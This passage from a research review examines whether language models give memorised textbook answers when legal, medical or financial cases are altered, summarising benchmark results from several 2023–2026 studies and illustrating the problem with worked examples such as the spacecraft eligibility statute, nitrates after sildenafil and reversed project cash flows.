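| Mistral Small 2603 | 73.4% | 67.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 34.7% |

Guessing would give 20%, so even the weakest of these models seems to have memorized some of the cases, and Gemini has memorized a great many. Yet fictitious citations lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. The models can usually identify the holding from the passage without relying on memorized case law.

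Some of the citation-only score may come from clues in the answer options. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from a professional-law exam, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still picked the right option 54.6% of the time. Such clues are probably weaker in CaseHOLD, where the wrong options are real, similarly worded holdings from other cases.

Sadhu and colleagues made a smaller change to CaseHOLD passages, replacing the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". Across six models, this changed between 0% and 21.7% of answers. They report the low figures alongside other evidence that a model's verdict often doesn't depend on the authority it cites. But the rest of the passage still supported the same holding, so a model was right not to change its answer. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant. If so, their result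 agrees with those of Arvin and Demir.

### Swapping the governing authority

A model could pass all these tests by never changing its answer, so Sadhu and colleagues also made changes that should reverse the verdict. They gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. They then kept the facts the same and asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

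In many cases, "no" is the right answer to both questions, so a model that answers "no" twice is correct. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on cases in which the court had found a violation of only one of the two articles. In these cases, a model must change its verdict to answer both questions correctly.

The researchers ran similar tests on US Supreme Court opinions and non-disclosure agreements. The model had to decide whether each opinion's subject was criminal procedure, and then whether it was economic activity. For the agreements, it had to decide whether the text contained one obligation or another. The table shows how often the model's verdict changed when it should have, and how often it changed when the researchers only reworded the question about Article 8.

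| Model | Question reworded (ideal: 0%) | Human-rights article swapped (ideal: 100%) | Supreme Court subject swapped (ideal: 100%) | Contract obligation swapped (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

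These results are poor. On the human-rights cases, none of the five models changed its verdict much more often than a program that tossed a coin for each question, which would do so half the time. The figures in the table are upper limits on the share of pairs with two correct answers, because a model that gets both questions wrong also changes its verdict.

The figures are rough because each comes from about 30 cases, or only 10 to 12 for the contracts. All five are small open models released in 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

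Llama-3-8B did especially badly on the human-rights cases. It changed its verdict 14.8% of the time after a harmless rewording, and only 21.4% of the time after a swap that should always have changed it. The other four models changed their verdicts more often after the swap, so they must have taken some account of the article.

Qwen3-8B's result is more puzzling. In the main sample, it was right about Article 8 88.9% of the time. With equal accuracy on Article 3 and independent errors, it would have changed its verdict in about 80% of the cases where it should have, rather than 48.1%. It may have formed a general view of whether the state had behaved badly and used that to answer both questions. Qwen3-8B-Base, a related base model, similarly leaned towards guilty verdicts in the Chinese criminal cases.

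None of this shows that the models were recalling a textbook answer. Swapping the article changes the question itself, as Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that misinterprets Article 3 could fail even if no familiar case influenced its answer. In Ann's letter, the question stays the same and only the terms of the offer change.

The results give lawyers a reason to distrust citations as evidence of reasoning. The prompt required the models to name the legal authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and test. A model can evidently name the right article and still reach the same verdict it would have reached under a different one.

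### When the right precedent is missing

Demir's main experiment also changed the correct answer, but by altering the options. In 1,670 of the CaseHOLD questions, he replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case and added an option saying that none of the holdings applied. The six generative models he tested, which answer in text, still chose a holding in between 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of these questions.

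In one passage, a court cites *In re Bernal* in declining to invent a remedy that might seem fairer in hindsight. When the true holding was removed from the options, all six models chose a statement about remedies sought too late, which came from a different case.

As with the medical exam questions that lacked their correct option, these errors can't come from repeating the familiar answer. Memorisation might even help, because a model that has memorised the holding in *Bernal* could detect that it is missing from the options. Gemini recognised the most cases from their citations and made the fewest of these errors among the generative models. But the pattern doesn't always hold, since GPT-6 Luna recognised more cases than GLM 5.3 Flash and still chose a wrong holding more often.

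Demir ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning settings, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting, so more reasoning might reduce the error. The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice questions. Demir notes that most of the models tested in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) produced legal arguments when the facts gave no basis for any, despite instructions to stop in that case.

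### Invented and altered statutes

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme first tested GPT-3 on questions about US tax provisions. It beat the best earlier published results but made clear errors, and its knowledge of the real statutes was imperfect. To rule out answers from memory, the researchers then wrote simple statutes that the model could not have seen in training. GPT-3 did poorly even on straightforward questions about them.

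Those errors, like the ones on Simpson and colleagues' invented spacecraft statute, suggest trouble applying a rule rather than a tendency to repeat a familiar answer. Models have since become much better at applying rules. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly every case under the spacecraft statute right, even though the statute's nested exceptions are harder than the simple rules given to GPT-3.

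To test how strongly memory influences a model's answers, researchers have to alter a law that the model already knows. Molfetta and colleagues came close to doing this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the real legal texts, and then with misleading versions of those texts. Another model had made the misleading versions by changing details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws, so that the text pointed to a wrong option.

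| Model | No text | Real text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |

The correct answer here is always the one under the real law. If Gemini had ignored the altered text and relied on memory, its score would have stayed at about 70%. Its score fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so the altered text must have led it towards wrong options. This is nearly the opposite of giving the familiar answer to an altered case.

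Molfetta and colleagues treat following the altered text as excessive trust in authority, since the prompt allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed misleading. That criticism is fair if a lawyer has unknowingly received a false version of a directive. But if a teacher asks students to assume that the directive has a different date, following the altered text is correct. Following Ann's letter is also correct, because she is free to decide how Ben must accept her offer. The prompt should therefore state whether the altered text is the law to apply or a document that might be wrong.

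These results may not carry over to the postal rule. Few people discuss the legal effect of one EU amending act on another, whereas the postal rule is a standard part of contract courses. A model might follow an altered text more readily when it has seen little about the law than when it has seen the usual answer many times.

The medical half of the same study gives this idea mixed support. Without any added text, the models were more accurate on MedQA questions than on EU law. GPT-OSS 120B scored 84.1% on MedQA without added text and 54.8% with misleading text, far above the 13.4% it scored with misleading text in EU law. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored slightly higher on MedQA without added text, at 86.9%, fell to 18.8% with misleading text.

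## Exceptions and contraindications that overturn a general rule

Ann could avoid the postal rule by wording her offer differently. Professionals more often have to apply exceptions that are already part of the rules. A permit is compulsory unless the applicant qualifies for a waiver, and a drug is the usual treatment unless something about the patient makes it dangerous (a contraindication). A model that keeps to the general rule when an exception applies gives the familiar answer to an altered case. A model can also make an exception the case doesn't warrant, and correcting either error can make the other more common.

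### The spacecraft rule, level by level

The invented Spacecraft Crew Certification Act, which Simpson and colleagues used to test language models, requires flight experience but then qualifies that requirement three times:

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| General rule | The applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence |
| Exception | Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt |
| Limit on the exception | The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions |
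| Override | Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt |

An applicant meets the requirement if any of these three conditions holds:

(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and mission not orbital) or (hours ≥ 1,000)

An invented applicant is 62, with 400 flight hours and no licence. She fails the general rule, but on a suborbital mission her age exempts her. If the mission becomes orbital, she loses the exemption and no longer qualifies. With 1,000 hours she would qualify again, even if she were 30, because the override doesn't depend on age.

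The table shows how many times each model answered correctly in three attempts at five of the scenarios in March 2026, when given the full text of the Act. All five applicants qualify, including the dolphin, because the Act excludes only one species, which is not the dolphin.

| Applicant | Qualifies under | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | Override | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
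| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | Override | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | Override | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dolphin, 1,200 hours, orbital | Override | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | General rule | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Simpson and colleagues think most of the models wrongly tied the override to age. That may explain some of Opus's errors, but it doesn't fit Sonnet's. Sonnet accepted a 22-year-old for an orbital mission but rejected a 25-year-old, who had more hours, for a suborbital one. It may have treated the override as an exception to the orbital limit only.

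Not all of these errors are missed exceptions. In the last row, the 60-year-old is one hour short of the override and has lost the age exemption, but needs neither, because 999 hours and a licence satisfy the general rule. Opus may have checked the exemptions, found that neither applied, and stopped there.

Opus repeated its seven errors in every rerun, so asking again would not have exposed them. (The one correct answer in the first row is hard to reconcile with Simpson and colleagues' statement that Opus failed every attempt at the scenarios it missed, but it makes little difference.)

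### A prompt that overcorrected

Simpson and colleagues then told Opus to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. It rejected four qualified applicants instead of seven, but approved 20 unqualified ones instead of none. Its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68.

Some of the people Opus approved had 499 flight hours, one short of the minimum. Others had expired medical certificates, or were over 60 and applying for orbital missions. Medical certificates are unrelated to flight experience, so the prompt seems to have made Opus more lenient in general rather than better at following the chain. Similarly, the defence-lawyer method reduced wrongful convictions in the Korean criminal cases but increased wrongful acquittals.

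GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right without the warning but got one wrong with it. Simpson and colleagues tested only one such prompt systematically, and another might work better. They also planned to try worked examples, self-criticism and a separate check of each route to eligibility, but had not done so by July 2026.

### Better scores under the same name

Opus 4.6 improved to a single error by April, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60, a change small enough to be chance. The newer Opus 4.7 got all 68 right.

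Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to unannounced updates by the developers. That is plausible, but their own test software could also have contributed. They say that the prompt and software stayed the same, yet they name a separate script for the April run. The software had previously cut off some of GPT-5.3's responses on a set of insurance questions, which lowered the model's published score from 64% to 27%. The researchers also withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4 because they couldn't reproduce it.

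The researchers' company, Aethis, sells the rule engine, which scored 68 out of 68 both times. The researchers marked every answer against the same encoded rules that the engine runs, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. The engine, which relied on Sonnet 4.6 to extract the facts from each case, got 94.8% right, and Opus 4.7 alone got 92.6%.

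### An insurance policy with five exceptions

The same researchers wrote a second chain of exceptions based on real insurance clauses for construction projects. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it does pay for damage that the defect causes to other property. It doesn't pay for damage that builders cause to reach the defect. If the project is worth at least £100 million, it pays for that access damage too, unless the fault was in the design. If the project is worth at least £500 million, it pays for access damage even when the fault was in the design.

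In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 insurance scenarios right. One error was rejecting a claim for access damage from a design fault on a project worth exactly £500 million. It accepted the same claim on an £800 million project, so it had evidently found the last exception but misapplied the cut-off. By April it answered this question correctly.

Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder scenarios and gave them to four configurations of the leading models. Three of the four applied an exception too broadly and approved a claim for access damage on a £200 million project. According to the answer key, the extra cover for large projects didn't apply because the damage wasn't a consequence of the defect's failure.

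The answer key could be wrong, though. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance specialist checked them. Simpson and colleagues cite a commentary in the policy text that supports their answer, but they also treat the models' disagreement with the key as proof that the models are wrong. When models from two companies agree on a different answer, a specialist should check the key.

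Only GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort matched the answer key. At its default setting, the same model did no extended reasoning on any of the 20 scenarios, and it got this one wrong. More reasoning may have helped, but a single question can't establish that.

### Exceptions that the model has to know

In *ContextAdapt*, the question describes a situation without stating the rule. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi, who designed the test, took rules and exceptions from professional codes in medicine, law, finance and national security. They tested 12 models in 2026, and their 24 exception scenarios form eight sets of three. One set concerns a solicitor who can't get instructions from a client:

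| Situation | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and filing clearly protects the client | File |
| The client has missed two calls, there is no deadline, and the solicitor hasn't tried every ordinary way to make contact | Keep trying |
| The client has been out of reach for two days, a deadline is near, and events have overtaken the client's last instruction | Act in the client's best interests, though this is a borderline case |

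The models missed these exceptions in only 3.5% of the relevant responses, but the wording made the clearest cases easy. The full version of the first scenario states that the solicitor has authority to act and that the filing is uncontroversial and protective, which are practically the conditions of the exception. The models did worse on the borderline scenarios, averaging 86.7% on a scale that gives half marks for a hedged answer.

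The low error rates also rest on very few scenarios. If the 3.5% refers to the eight clearest cases, which 12 models each answered ten times, then about 34 of 960 responses were wrong. A single awkward scenario, with 120 responses, could account for all the errors. The comparison with ordinary scenarios is just as fragile. The models scored 2.5 points lower on exceptions overall, but that result ranges from 5.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher when one group of related scenarios is left out at a time.

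### When high stakes look like an exception

A second experiment in *ContextAdapt* suggests that models over-apply some exceptions much more often than the 1.3% rate in the main test. Doctors may break confidentiality to prevent serious harm. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of their confidentiality scenarios, but kept both below the level of harm that would justify disclosure, so the doctor should have kept the secret in either case.

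Ten of the 12 models did worse on the high-stakes version. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30.0%, and Command A's from 96.2% to 53.8%. The models seem to have treated the seriousness of the harm as a reason to disclose, even though the case did not meet the conditions for the exception.

Some models also acted as if doctors didn't need to mention minor matters, an exception that the professional codes don't contain. In these scenarios, doctors' duty to be open with patients applied whether the omitted information had serious or minor consequences. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the consequences were serious and 8.8% when they were minor.

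These results depend on the threshold for disclosure, which doctors might disagree about. No professional checked the scenarios or the expected answers. Three of the tested language models marked the responses.

### Omitted exceptions in Chinese law

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested legal agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. These agents are models that work in several steps and can use tools, here to search for laws and cases. The researchers sorted errors into 27 types, including "exception omission". An agent would make this error if it found a company liable for breaking a contract without considering that an event beyond the company's control had excused it.

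Their definition requires that the agent ignore the exception completely, that the exception determine the answer, and that the final answer be wrong as a result. This failure is very close to giving the familiar answer to an altered case. The definition excludes agents that overlooked an exception but still reached the right answer.

Each system in the paper made at least one error in most of its attempts, with rates ranging from 89.0% to 98.7% across systems. These headline figures count all 27 types of error, from inventing a statute to misusing a search tool, so they don't measure how often agents omitted an exception.

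Zhou and colleagues also selected for difficulty by giving each closed question to six models four times and keeping it only if all 24 attempts failed. This makes high error rates likely. It also tends to retain questions with a wrong answer key, because correct answers to those are marked wrong. Legal experts checked the answers afterwards, which should have removed many of these questions.

### Chest pain after sildenafil

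Nitrates widen the blood vessels and are a standard treatment for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Sildenafil (Viagra) slows the breakdown of the chemical signal through which nitrates work, so taking the two together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors therefore avoid giving nitrates within 24 hours of sildenafil, or 48 hours of tadalafil, a similar drug that lasts longer. As with the patient who had no brain, a fact about the patient, here a recent dose of either drug, overrides the general rule.

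Suppose a 58-year-old man with angina has his usual chest pain, normal blood pressure, and no reason to avoid nitrates. Should he use his nitrate spray? The table gives five versions of this question as an illustration and does not report results from any model.

| Version | Recent medicines | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | None | Yes |
| Harmless edit | Paracetamol three hours ago | Yes |
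| Altered case | Sildenafil three hours ago | No |
| Altered case, longer-acting drug | Tadalafil 36 hours ago | No |
| Comparison case | Sildenafil five days ago | Yes |

A model that answers "yes" every time is following the general rule and ignoring the contraindication. But the warning about sildenafil is also standard textbook material, and it may appear so often in training data that a model answers "no" whenever a question mentions the drug. Such a model would get the first altered case right without accounting for when the man took the tablet, and would wrongly advise against the spray five days later.

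The tadalafil question identifies models that apply the 24-hour limit to both drugs. The test would be harder if the patient were a woman taking sildenafil for high blood pressure in the arteries of her lungs, a less familiar use. If a model failed, the usual separate check would be needed to confirm that it knows nitrates are unsafe with sildenafil.

### Mistakes with the right guideline in the prompt

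Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built a much larger medical test in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They used Google's Gemini models to turn *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work, into 3,200 patient scenarios. The correct plan can depend on the severity of the illness, the patient's other conditions, earlier treatment or a contraindication.

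The lowest of the four grades was for a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign. Gemini 3.8 Flash got that grade in 0.49% of its responses when it had no guideline to consult, so at most about one response in 200 got it for a contraindicated treatment. The rate must be higher among patients who had a contraindication, but it is difficult to say how much higher because the scenarios don't come in pairs with and without one.

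Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave the model the right guideline. It followed the recommendations in 83.1% of responses without the guideline, 92.4% with the full article and 96.2% with only the relevant excerpt. They then used the same model to sort the remaining errors. Misapplied cut-offs, contraindications and rules for particular kinds of patient formed one group, which made up 1.99% of all responses with the full article and 0.82% with the excerpt.

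In one such case, a woman's blood counts were getting worse 72 hours after a caesarean. She had few platelets, was anaemic and was losing red blood cells. These are signs of HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy. But according to the guideline, a decline beyond 72 hours rules out uncomplicated HELLP and points to acute myeloid leukaemia. Gemini diagnosed persistent HELLP or a clotting disorder of the small blood vessels, and never mentioned leukaemia. Bergamaschi and colleagues think it anchored on her recent delivery. The clotting disorder was a reasonable suspicion, so omitting leukaemia was the more serious fault.

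Another patient had back pain with a weak foot and a reduced ankle reflex, both signs of nerve damage. Doctors don't usually scan uncomplicated back pain in the first six weeks, but the guideline calls for an immediate scan when there are signs like these. Gemini ordered the scan in most attempts when it was given the excerpt, but with the full article it usually delayed the scan or decided against it, applying the six-week rule to a patient the rule didn't cover. Experienced accountants in the tax study similarly let a rule they used constantly interfere with a case they had just read.

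The training data alone can't explain this difference, because the model and the patient were the same both times. The full article added rules for other kinds of patients, and Gemini appears to have picked the wrong one. A hospital could reduce such errors by giving a model only the relevant passage, but someone would first have to select it correctly, and an excerpt can leave out too much. In a case of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model missed the antibiotics because they appeared only in another section of the article.

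These error groups are rough because no clinician checked them. Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded the responses, and its grades matched physicians' grades in 89% of a sample of 200.

### Doctors and the same conditions

Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios, then revised them after seeing advice from Gemini 3 Flash. They followed the guidelines in 50.5% of their first plans and 70.0% of the revised ones. The number of plans with the lowest grade fell from four (2.0%) to two (1.0%).

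In one case, a 68-year-old man had a flare-up of arthritis in his knee. The usual treatment, anti-inflammatory tablets, was unsuitable because he was taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that makes those tablets riskier for the kidneys. Both the doctor and the model recognised the risk and preferred an anti-inflammatory applied to the skin.

In another case, a woman had clear signs of an underactive thyroid but hadn't had a blood test, and the model recommended starting hormone tablets at once. Under the guideline, treatment should wait until a blood test confirms the diagnosis, and the doctor rejected the model's advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often doctors catch such errors.

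### Rules that depend on the country or the year

The same researchers also wrote 731 pairs of scenarios in which American and international guidelines differ. In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes but only a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their risk. The international version follows British guidance, which routinely offers statins only when the risk is 10% or more.

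Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 points lower on the international versions, even though the prompt named the region. Some answers used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but still applied American criteria. When the models had the right regional guideline, the gap shrank to 5.4 points, so about half of it seems to have arisen because the models lacked or failed to retrieve the local rule. The rest may have arisen because the international scenarios were harder, or because the models still tended to apply the American rule even when they had the correct one.

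Guidelines also change. In 2025, the American threshold for drug treatment of mildly raised blood pressure fell from a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% to 7.5%. A man with a risk of 8.4% would previously have received only lifestyle advice, but now qualifies for medication. On 630 scenarios based on recent changes like this one, the models followed the current guideline 70.9% of the time without help. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points on average, and supplying the updated guideline raised it by 15.0.

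### Why the error rates differ so much

| Test | Did the model have the rule? | How researchers chose the cases | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Yes | 48 initial cases and 20 written after seeing models fail | Any wrong verdict | 10.3% |
| Simpson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Yes | The same 68 cases | Any wrong verdict | 1.5% |
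| *ContextAdapt*, 12 models | No | Exceptions in professional codes | Missed exceptions | 3.5% |
| *ContextAdapt*, 12 models | No | Exceptions in professional codes | Unwarranted exceptions | 1.3% |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes, in a full article | Conditions in clinical guidelines | Misapplied conditions | 1.99% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 18 systems | It could search for it | Closed questions that six models always failed, plus open questions | Any of 27 types of error | 89.0–98.7% |

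Having the rule didn't guarantee a low error rate. Opus had the whole spacecraft Act and still made more errors in March than the *ContextAdapt* models, which had to rely on memory. But Opus had to combine several conditions in the Act, while most of the professional scenarios depended on a single well-known exception. Simpson and colleagues had also written 20 of their 68 cases to target errors they had already seen.

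The rates also have different denominators. Bergamaschi and colleagues divide by all responses, including those about patients with no special condition. If only one scenario in ten had such a condition, an overall rate of 1.99% would mean that the model got about 20% of those scenarios wrong. The spacecraft figures have the same problem, because the 68 cases include applicants who need no exemption.

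To make such tests comparable, researchers would have to report missed exceptions as a share of the cases where an exception applied, and unwarranted exceptions as a share of the cases where none did.

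## Finance problems with a changed condition

Finance students learn to accept a project if its internal rate of return is higher than the cost of capital, the return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. This rule holds only if the project costs money first and pays it back later, a condition that often goes unstated.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often models still give the textbook answer when a condition like this is changed across a set of standard finance problems. The evidence for finance is therefore indirect, coming from questions altered in other ways and from studies of what models have memorized about past markets.

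### A project that pays first

Suppose a project costs 100 today and returns 120 in a year, and the cost of capital is 10%. The internal rate of return is the discount rate *r* at which the project breaks even:

−100 + 120/(1 + r) = 0, so r = 20%

The 20% return is above the 10% cost of capital, so the rule is to accept. Net present value, which converts future money into today's money at the cost of capital, leads to the same decision because it is positive: −100 + 120/1.10 = +9.09.

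If the firm instead receives 100 today and pays out 120 in a year, the internal rate of return is still 20%. Both signs in the equation change, but its solution doesn't. At a 10% cost of capital, however, the net present value is 100 − 120/1.10 = −9.09. The firm should refuse, because it would in effect be borrowing at 20%. The table is an illustration and contains no results from any model.

| Version | Today | In a year | Internal rate of return | Net present value | Correct answer | Textbook rule |
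|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | −100 | +120 | 20% | +9.09 | Accept | Accept |
| Harmless edit | −200 | +240 | 20% | +18.18 | Accept | Accept |
| Altered case | +100 | −120 | 20% | −9.09 | Reject | Accept |
| Comparison case | +100 | −105 | 5% | +4.55 | Accept | Reject |

The comparison case shows whether a model rejects every project with reversed cash flows. The question should ask only whether to go ahead with the project, because a model told to calculate the net present value will reach the right decision in all four versions without detecting the reversal.

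A change in timing can also make a familiar formula give the wrong answer. At a discount rate of 5%, payments of 1,000 a year for five years are worth 4,329 today if each one comes at the end of the year, as textbook problems usually assume. If each comes at the start of the year, they are worth 5% more, or 4,546.

In this case, researchers could identify the mistake from the wrong answer. A model that answers 4,329 has used the year-end formula, and one that answers 4,123 has divided by 1.05 instead of multiplying. Most other wrong totals would come from arithmetic slips. Researchers could therefore count textbook answers without interpreting the model's reasoning.

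### Exam questions with a missing premise

Models know the standard material well. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) describes how they went from poor results in 2023 to passing scores on the exams for Chartered Financial Analyst, a leading qualification for investment professionals.

The closest thing to a direct test is *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which removes a condition instead of changing it. It deletes something needed to reach a unique answer, such as the valuation model or the accounting standard, from CFA-style questions in English and accounting questions in Chinese. A further version also replaces the correct option with "none of the above". The table shows accuracy for the five general-purpose models among the 15 tested.

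| Model | English: original | Premise removed | Correct option also removed | Chinese: original | Premise removed | Correct option also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 68.2% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 84.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 89.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 80.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4% | 88.8% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 92.0% | 44.9% |
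| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 36.2% |

Oddly, most scores rose when the questions became unanswerable. One sample question may show why. The original states that a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised version omits that figure and requires the model to find it, but the answer key still lists 25, so a model that guesses 25 is marked correct. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that lucky guesses may have raised the English scores. They attribute lower Chinese scores to the ambiguity of Chinese words, but only GPT-5.1-mini's Chinese score fell by more than about a point, and three other models' scores rose by at least 11 points.

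As with the altered medical exams, the large drops in accuracy on the last version can't show that models returned to the familiar answer. When 25 was removed from the bond question, GPT-5.1-mini chose 20. Dai and colleagues think models fill a gap with a common scenario from their training data. This is close to the failure discussed here, but their accuracy figures don't measure how many wrong answers fit such a scenario.

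The evaluation also tested whether models that chose "none of the above" could name the missing premise. The open model gpt-oss-120b chose it for 89.1% of the English questions but identified the premise in only 20.7%. On the Chinese questions, the figures were 84.6% and 1.1%. Some of this model's other results look like errors, since it scored only 10.5% on the complete Chinese questions, and its scores with and without the correct option are identical to two decimal places in both languages.

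*FinTrust* (2025) also found that models struggle when information is missing. On a scale of 1 to 6, eight models scored between 5.6 and 5.9 on answerable finance questions, and between 3.1 and 4.5 on questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied text. The size of the gap is uncertain because each kind of question had a different grading prompt.

### Altered tables, distractions and new numbers

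*V-FiLLM* (2026) altered financial tables in six ways. On companies' quarterly reports, the average score fell by 27.3 points for Gemma-31B and 29.6 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Both models did very badly when the alteration involved units, because they mostly used the numbers without taking account of the label at the top of the table. If a label changes from thousands to millions, a model that misses the change will be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The model may have defaulted to the more usual unit or ignored units altogether. Adding irrelevant text did less harm, lowering scores by under 20 points.

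*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, a subject close to finance, with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the models did worse with it. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for those with no reasoning mode, a difference that could be due to chance.

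The textbook answer would still have been correct in these problems, so the errors show that the added passages distracted the models. In medicine, details about hobbies and holiday plans barely affected the strongest models, but Akimitsu's passages were about economics and presumably more tempting to use. Models lost 17.6 points on the quarter of problems they had rated easiest and 6.1 on the quarter they had rated hardest, partly because they had often failed the hardest problems even without the passage.

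Several other finance tests leave the method unchanged. *FinChain* (2025) tested 26 models on problem templates that cover 58 topics and can produce unlimited problems with new figures. He, Wang and colleagues generate new problems from a bank of financial formulas in *FinMathBench*. The tax part of *RuleArena* (2024) asks models to work out income tax from the official US rules. These tests make it harder to answer by remembering a particular question. However, a model that always applies the standard formula could do well on the first two, and the tax problems have no matched altered versions.

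Two designs come closer to what is needed. The first, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), contains 36 strategies for reducing tax, each with a substitute step that makes the strategy fail. In one, the new step gives a party the sole power to take a trust's income or capital, which removes the tax saving. But these strategies are complicated, so a model that approves both versions may never have learned why the new step matters.

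*FinForesight* (2026) pairs a favourable and an adverse fictional announcement about a company, keeping its last 30 closing prices the same. The model must predict whether the stock will beat or trail a benchmark. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a model that always predicts the stock will beat the benchmark would score 50% on balanced pairs, although its robust accuracy would be zero.

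### Remembered markets

When a model is asked to "forecast" a past event, its training data may already include the outcome. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for historical economic data, giving only the name of the series and the date. For 1990 to September 2023, its unemployment figures were wrong by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Its closing values for the S&P 500, the main US share index, were off by 0.61%, compared with 16.9% for dates after its training data ended.

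The researchers then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. They scored whether it correctly said growth was above or below 2.5%.

| Where the instruction appeared | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct when it answered, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
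| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

The restriction had almost no effect when it appeared only in the developer's standing instructions. When it appeared in the user's message, the model declined most of the later questions and did worse on the rest. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that such forecasts are still unusable, because a model that has forgotten the figures would look the same as one that is withholding them.

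In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only information from the previous day or earlier for each date. Its S&P 500 figures were still within 0.81% on average, but this is limited evidence of recall because the model could use the previous day's close, and the index usually moves little in a day. For dates after its training data ended, the model came within 0.64% when the researchers supplied the two previous closes. The direction of the change is better evidence. GPT-4o got it right 69.6% of the time despite the instruction, compared with 54.4% for the later dates with the two closes supplied.

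Remembered history can also override the data in a question. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models real monthly economic data labelled with a date five and a half years off, and asked for investment hypotheses. The models' pessimism followed the false dates rather than the data, so they were pessimistic about calm data labelled with a month in the 2008 financial crisis. This happened in all six models from the 2026 generation and four of five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect of dates reliably.

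This resembles an altered case because the model relies more on a familiar story than on the evidence supplied. But the date is also part of the question, and the model can't know that the label is false and the data are true. The best answer would point out the mismatch, but the score counts only predicted directions.

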